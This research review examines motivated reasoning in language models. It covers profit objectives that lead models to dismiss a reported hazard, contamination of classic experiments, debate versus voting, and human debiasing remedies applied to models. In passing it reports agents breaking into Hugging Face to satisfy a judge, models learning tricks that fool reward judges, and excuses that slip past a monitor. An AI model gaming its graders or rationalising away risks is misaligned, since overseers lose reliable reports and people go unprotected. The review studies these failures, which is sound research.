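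Across 3,600 trials, including some with a second version of the instruction, the profit objective increased the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. More than 99% of the models' chains of thought acknowledged the danger, but under the profit objective they used financial arguments more often to dismiss the risk and less often to support escalation.

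A model could simply be obeying an instruction to put profit first. In reply, So argues that the models also rated the danger itself as less severe, although the document was the same. An obedient assistant could have reported the same danger and recommended doing less about it. This reply is not decisive because, as So acknowledges, a model might have taken "severity" to mean severity for the business.

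The details also conflict with a simple account based on directional goals. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to use sound business judgement increased dismissals by 7.2 points, nearly as much as a bare profit objective did, although it hardly names a preferred conclusion. An objective based only on safety had no detectable effect, though on that account it should have made the models more cautious. Three of the eight models in the main experiment, from Alibaba, Google and Anthropic, barely responded to the profit objective.

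Even so, the experiment shows that bias can appear without a new identity. A better explanation is that bias appears when something in the prompt favours one answer, whether a character's loyalties or an employer's objective. This explanation covers only biases that a prompt creates. Training can also create a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt, as in Howe and Carroll's experiment, and the chains of thought that Wan and colleagues studied favoured a model's first answer without any assigned identity.

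This explanation would be weakened if models with no persona or objective moved towards a party's position whenever they expected to justify a party affiliation, as people did. It would also be weakened if a conservative persona made a model misread the skin-rash table as often as the gun-control one, because a conservative has no political reason to prefer either answer about a rash. To test the part about imitation separately, researchers could ask one copy of a model to be a conservative voter and another to predict how such a voter would read the table. If the first made many more errors than the second predicted, imitation would be an incomplete explanation.

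*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats human reasoning on the gun-control task as a kind of pattern completion, so imitation may distinguish models from people less than it seems to. On this account, a partisan's train of thought starts from the idea that her political identity depends on gun control being effective, and this idea steers everything that follows. If this is right, the partisan and the model with a persona may be doing something similar once they have started. They still differ in that the partisan had her identity before the experiment and will keep it afterwards, while a researcher can reverse the model's by changing a word.

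### Recognizing a famous experiment

A model might also recognize a famous experiment from its training text and give the response that participants are known for, a problem researchers call contamination. This may have happened when GPT-4o wrote essays about Putin.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to detect it by varying five classic experiments in two ways. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. Separately, the task was either the textbook version or an altered one with the same structure but invented content. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, for example, participants say which line matches a reference line after several other people have all given the same wrong answer. The altered version used strings of made-up symbols instead of lines.

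The table shows four of the effects in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, without a persona. Conformity is the share of answers that followed the group. Framing is how much more often the model chose a sure option over a gamble when the prompt described the outcomes as gains instead of losses. Anchoring is how far the model's estimate moved toward a suggested number, where 1 means all the way. Sunk cost is how much more the model favored continuing a failing project when money had already been spent on it.

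| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Altered, unnamed | Altered, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model showed conformity and framing effects only when the prompt named the experiment. In some answers it stated which line was correct and then chose the group's answer, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. The framing effect was larger in the altered version, so the model wasn't simply recalling the textbook result. But it may have learned what generally happens in framing experiments and acted that out with new content.

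Anchoring depended on what the model knew. The model ignored the suggested number when asked about a real quantity and adopted it almost exactly when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that adopting the number could be sensible in the second case, because the model had no other information.

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, showed the clearest sign of recall. When the prompt named Asch's experiment and gave the model an agreeable persona, it conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials but only 3.8% of altered ones. The two versions were not perfectly matched, because the altered task was harder for the Llama models, which made errors on up to 10% of trials even without a group.

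In the fifth experiment, the model was asked to divide points between members of two trivial groups, and the main result was that it sometimes refused. When the prompt named the textbook experiment, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with an agreeable persona and 1.9% with a disagreeable one. If other models behave similarly, adding a persona changes how often a model answers as well as what it says, which makes the two political studies harder to compare.

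Bose tested only the conformity experiment on more than one model, and most of the altered versions used a single scenario. Some persona descriptions also nearly specified the result, since the agreeable persona "values group harmony highly". The study did not test whether giving an experiment the wrong name would produce the effect associated with that name. None of the five experiments was about motivated reasoning, so they show how contamination could affect such research but don't show that it has.

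Contamination normally makes models look more human, so it is a poor explanation for the weak correlations that Pate and colleagues found. It is a more serious problem for the persona study because the gun-control task is well known. A safer version would invent two parties that disagree about whether ferry subsidies reduce drownings. A model with a persona loyal to one of them would have no published result to repeat, although it could still imitate how partisans generally treat inconvenient numbers.

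## Which human remedies for biased reasoning work on models

Psychologists have found ways to reduce biased reasoning, including having people argue in a group, having someone else review their reasoning, making them accountable to an audience, and asking them to consider the opposite. Each is supposed to act on a cause of bias in people that a model may not share.

Most of the evidence from models also comes from mathematics and general-knowledge questions, where a model can be wrong without favouring any conclusion. A remedy could raise a model's score on such questions without reducing how often it makes convenient excuses.

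### Group argument

In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about 9% of people get this right alone. When Moshman and Geil (1998) had people discuss the task in groups, 75% of the groups solved it.

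According to the interactionist theory, the improvement occurs because people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Mercier reports that on problems like this, a single member with the right answer nearly always convinces the rest. Discussion works best when members disagree but share an interest in being right. When they agree from the start, they tend to collect arguments for their shared view without examining them.

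Methods other than argument may also help. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* replaced discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions, and people learned just as much. It attributes this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs.

In the usual form of debate between models, several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Du and colleagues (2023) reported that this improved arithmetic, factual answers and short biographies. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five debate methods with simpler ones, using four models and nine benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat answering directly in 34 of 45 comparisons. But each debate method significantly beat one model reasoning step by step in at most 20% of the 36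 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of the early success therefore came from comparing debate with a weak alternative.

Debate also produces many answers to each question, and a vote among many answers can improve accuracy without any argument. Suppose a model chooses between two options and is right with probability p each time. The chance that most of nine independent answers are right is

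Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of nine. If p is 0.7, the vote is right 90% of the time.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) used such votes as a control. It tested 23 open-weight models, most of them small, and compared a three-round debate among three copies of the same model with a vote among nine separate answers. The table shows average accuracy.

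| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on three of the tasks, but it never clearly beat the vote, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens. Debate had looked 1.8 points worse than voting until the researchers noticed that long debates were overflowing the space available for text. The same fault could explain some of the failures in other studies. *Debate or Vote* (2025) also found that voting did about as well as debate, including with a larger model and mostly also with agents in different roles.

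A vote can't correct a bias that all the answers share. If a trained preference lowers each answer's chance of being right to 40%, a majority vote among nine is right only 27% of the time. Argument might do better, because one good objection could persuade a mistaken majority. But identical copies of a model are unlikely to produce that objection, since their disagreements come mostly from randomness in word choice and they often defer to one another. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten identical small models adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and letting each model correct its own work gave better accuracy for the computation used.

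### A direct test of the theory

If Mercier and Sperber's account applies to models, a mixed group should do better than a group of copies. In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) tested this prediction and two others from the theory: that agents produce arguments lazily and that they evaluate other agents' arguments vigilantly.

In the main experiment, four models with between 3 and 675 billion parameters answered 100 questions about common misconceptions. Each model criticised the others' answers, with instructions to look for mistakes, and then revised its own. The group's scores rose over four rounds and moved closer together. They did not rise when the criticism was irrelevant, and they hardly changed when each model revised its answers alone. Groups of four copies of the same model gained nothing from debate, whatever the model's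 size.

This fits the prediction about diversity, but the mixed group also contained a very large model that the others could learn from. That model had no stronger model to criticize it and gained less than the others. In another experiment, a group of different small models got worse as the debate went on, so diversity isn't enough unless the models also have some competence.

The evidence on laziness and vigilance is much weaker. Pecher compared the models' answers to ten of the questions in debate and alone. He reports 18 more correct answers in debate, out of 200, but the differences he lists add up to 16, and two of those were in the initial answers, before any model had read a criticism. The largest model did worse in debate than alone in every round. Even a clear advantage for debate would show only that other models' criticism is useful, not that a model judges its own arguments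 more leniently.

Pecher also checked what followed good and bad criticism. When critics supported the right answer, the revised answer was right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% when they supported a wrong one. The gap could reflect vigilance, or just easy questions, on which both the critics and the model they criticise are likely to be right anyway. The transcripts contain at least one failure of vigilance, in which Qwen3 Coder gradually convinced the whole group that Mistral Large was also a Qwen3 Coder model, though the record plainly showed otherwise. Such confusion about who was speaking would make it hard for a person to remember whom to trust.

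Pecher ran no significance tests and calls his results suggestive. He also didn't compare debate with a vote that used the same number of prompts. Four agents debating 100 questions for four rounds need 6,800 prompts, or 68 per question, which is enough for a very large vote.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng made that comparison for mixed groups. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 1.04 percentage points lower than a vote among nine answers from the same models. The mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. Mixing models therefore seems to improve the discussion, which is consistent with the theory and with what Zhang and colleagues found, but voting works at least as well with the same models. Giving copies different personalities lowered accuracy, most of all when the personalities were nearly the same.

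Debate might still counter motivated reasoning better than voting does, because a vote is unreliable when the agents share a preference. Researchers could test this by training a preference into some agents but not others and seeing which side's arguments prevail.

### Review by someone else

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to have people review their own arguments without knowing it. Participants solved five logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant. For one problem, the explanation was their own, and the researchers told them they had originally given a different answer.

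Among the participants who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. In the first experiment, they rejected more of their arguments for wrong answers (66%) than for right ones (41%). By contrast, when participants in the second experiment had to justify a quick first answer, they nearly always kept it, and they were no more likely to drop it if it was wrong.

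About half the participants noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them from these figures. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the rest may not have been paying attention. An inattentive person might well stick with whatever answer the screen attributed to her. But she would reject her good and bad arguments about equally often, so inattention doesn't easily explain why participants rejected the bad ones more often.

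Trouche and colleagues think people are lenient towards any argument whose conclusion they already accept, which includes nearly all of their own. Something similar can happen in a model. Wan and colleagues found that a strong initial belief made a model less likely to follow a chain of thought that opposed it. People may be more flexible, since Mercier reports that on problems like the bat and ball, a good argument for the right answer is as likely to convince people who are very confident in a wrong answer as people who are less confident.

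For a model, it matters where the bias is stored:

| Reviewer | What it shares with the original reasoner | What the review might correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | The weights and the text of its earlier reasoning | Slips that it notices on a second reading |
| The same model in a fresh conversation | The weights | Errors that came from a chance turn in the earlier text |
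| A different model | Perhaps similar training text | Preferences that training gave only to the first model |

The evidence for this ordering is mostly indirect. When the models in Pecher's main experiment reviewed their own answers over several rounds, their scores barely changed. Debates between copies of the same model resemble review by that model in a fresh conversation, because each copy reads an answer it didn't write. Those debates overturned fewer wrong majorities than debates between different models. However, a different model may be a better reviewer only because it is more capable. Howe and Carroll's stronger monitor caught nearly all the excuses that a copy of the original model missed.

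Researchers could repeat Trouche's experiment on models with far more control. They could show a fresh copy of a model an argument the model had written earlier and change only whether it is labelled as the model's own or another model's. The copy wouldn't remember writing the argument, so researchers wouldn't have to exclude half their participants, though the model might still recognise its own style. If the label made no difference but a fresh conversation did, the leniency would come from the earlier text rather than from anything like pride of authorship.

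### Accountability

Expecting to justify a judgement can make people less biased, but Lerner and Tetlock, who reviewed the research in 1999, concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly under certain conditions. One is that people don't know the audience's views, since someone who knows what her manager wants to hear can simply say it. Another is that they learn about the audience before they make up their minds, because people who have already decided will look for ways to defend their decision.

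An instruction to be accurate may do little, even when given in advance. It had no effect on people in the energy-law experiment that Pate and colleagues repeated with models.

Accountability works on people because they care about their reputation. Telling a model "an expert will review your reasoning" can change its answer even if no one, including the expert, will have any power over the model later. People who expect an expert reader often write more carefully, and a model trained on their text may do the same. But the sentence could equally lead the model to write what experts like to read, or to look for ways to satisfy the judge, as many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

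A developer can give the judge real power by using its verdict as reward. This changes both of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A warning before the decision becomes unnecessary, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves, whether or not the model was told it would be judged. The judge's views also soon become known, because it scores so many responses during training.

Using several judges could restore some of the uncertainty. Suppose one judge adds 1 to the score of any response that cites an authority, while another subtracts 1. If the developer picks between them at random for each response, citing an authority doesn't change the average score. But a model could still raise its score by exploiting a weakness that both judges share, and the trick that Liu and colleagues' models learned from one judge also worked on another. If the judges score the chain of thought, training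 may also make the reasoning look better without improving it.

### Considering the opposite

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people judging evidence on capital punishment to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves whether they would have found a study equally convincing if its results had pointed the other way. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, because people often don't think of the case against their own view, and telling them to be fair doesn't bring it to mind.

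Models can have the same gap. When Wan and colleagues' model strongly favoured an answer, its chains of thought included less about why the other options were wrong. A prompt can easily fill the gap, because most models will produce counterarguments on request, but those counterarguments may not affect the decision.

Debate methods provide some direct evidence on whether assigning a model to disagree improves answers. In one method that Zhang and colleagues tested, an "angel" argues for an answer, a "devil" argues against it, and a judge decides. This method was never significantly better than step-by-step reasoning by a single model. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 52% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, while the single model scored 73%. On everyday knowledge, it scored 68% and the single model scored 83%.

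One likely reason is that a capable model's first answer is usually right, so most of the objections are to correct answers. Suppose that 80% of first answers are right, and that an opposing argument overturns 10% of the right answers and repairs 30% of the wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

0.20 × 0.30 − 0.80 × 0.10 = −0.02,

a loss of two percentage points. If only half the first answers are right, the same argument produces a gain of ten points. Considering the opposite should therefore help most where a model is often wrong, as it may be when a trained preference conflicts with a policy. Such cases are a much better test of the remedy than mathematics problems.

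The prompts that Dash and colleagues used to reduce political bias in models with personas were largely ineffective, and asking a model for counterarguments has a similar weakness. It makes the model more likely to include them in its chain of thought, but it doesn't necessarily change how the answer depends on that chain. The model can list three objections, dismiss them in a sentence and give the answer it would have given anyway.

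Training with a reward for accuracy acts on the answer as well as the chain of thought, so it can strengthen both sound objections and answers that reflect them. The developer doesn't have to ask for counterarguments. Kim and colleagues' models began to question their own answers under a reward almost entirely for accuracy. People can also acquire this habit through practice. Mercier cites studies in which students who had argued extensively with others later wrote more balanced essays, with more counterarguments and better evidence.

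Rewarding a model for including counterarguments would be riskier than rewarding it for accuracy, because a grader could reward weak objections that the model included only to dismiss. An accuracy reward avoids this problem but needs a reliable answer key. Many policy decisions have none, and a key written by someone who shares the model's bias would train the model to defend that bias.

### Copying, resetting and retraining

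Developers can erase a model's first opinion, ask it again and compare the two answers. This allows them to use remedies that would be impossible with people, whose first opinions can't be erased.

Developers can actually run Lord, Lepper and Preston's thought experiment. They could show one copy of the model a table whose figures favour gun control, and another copy the same table with the labels swapped, so that the figures count against it. If the model reads one table correctly and misreads the other, the developers have found a bias without asking the model how fair it was. A person who had just read one table would probably recognise the other, so psychologists usually give the two versions to different people and compare averages, which can reveal a bias in the group without showing who has it.

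Resetting also lets a developer separate an assessment from the pressure on it. The developer could ask one copy to assess a workplace hazard without telling it about profit, save the assessment, and then give it to another copy that has to weigh the cost of acting. A human safety inspector who knows that her employer is short of money can't forget it while she assesses the hazard. Using separate copies wouldn't remove a preference stored in the weights, because every copy would have it.

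If a model has acquired a preference that biases its reasoning, the developer can retrain it or go back to weights saved before it acquired the preference. Retraining can correct every copy at once, but it also spreads any mistake to all of them. An earlier version can serve as a check on the later model, but it needs to do more than read the later model's reasoning. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the original Llama model sometimes accepted excuses written by its retrained copy. It would be safer to give the earlier version only the policy and the case, have it decide independently, and investigate where the two decisions differ.
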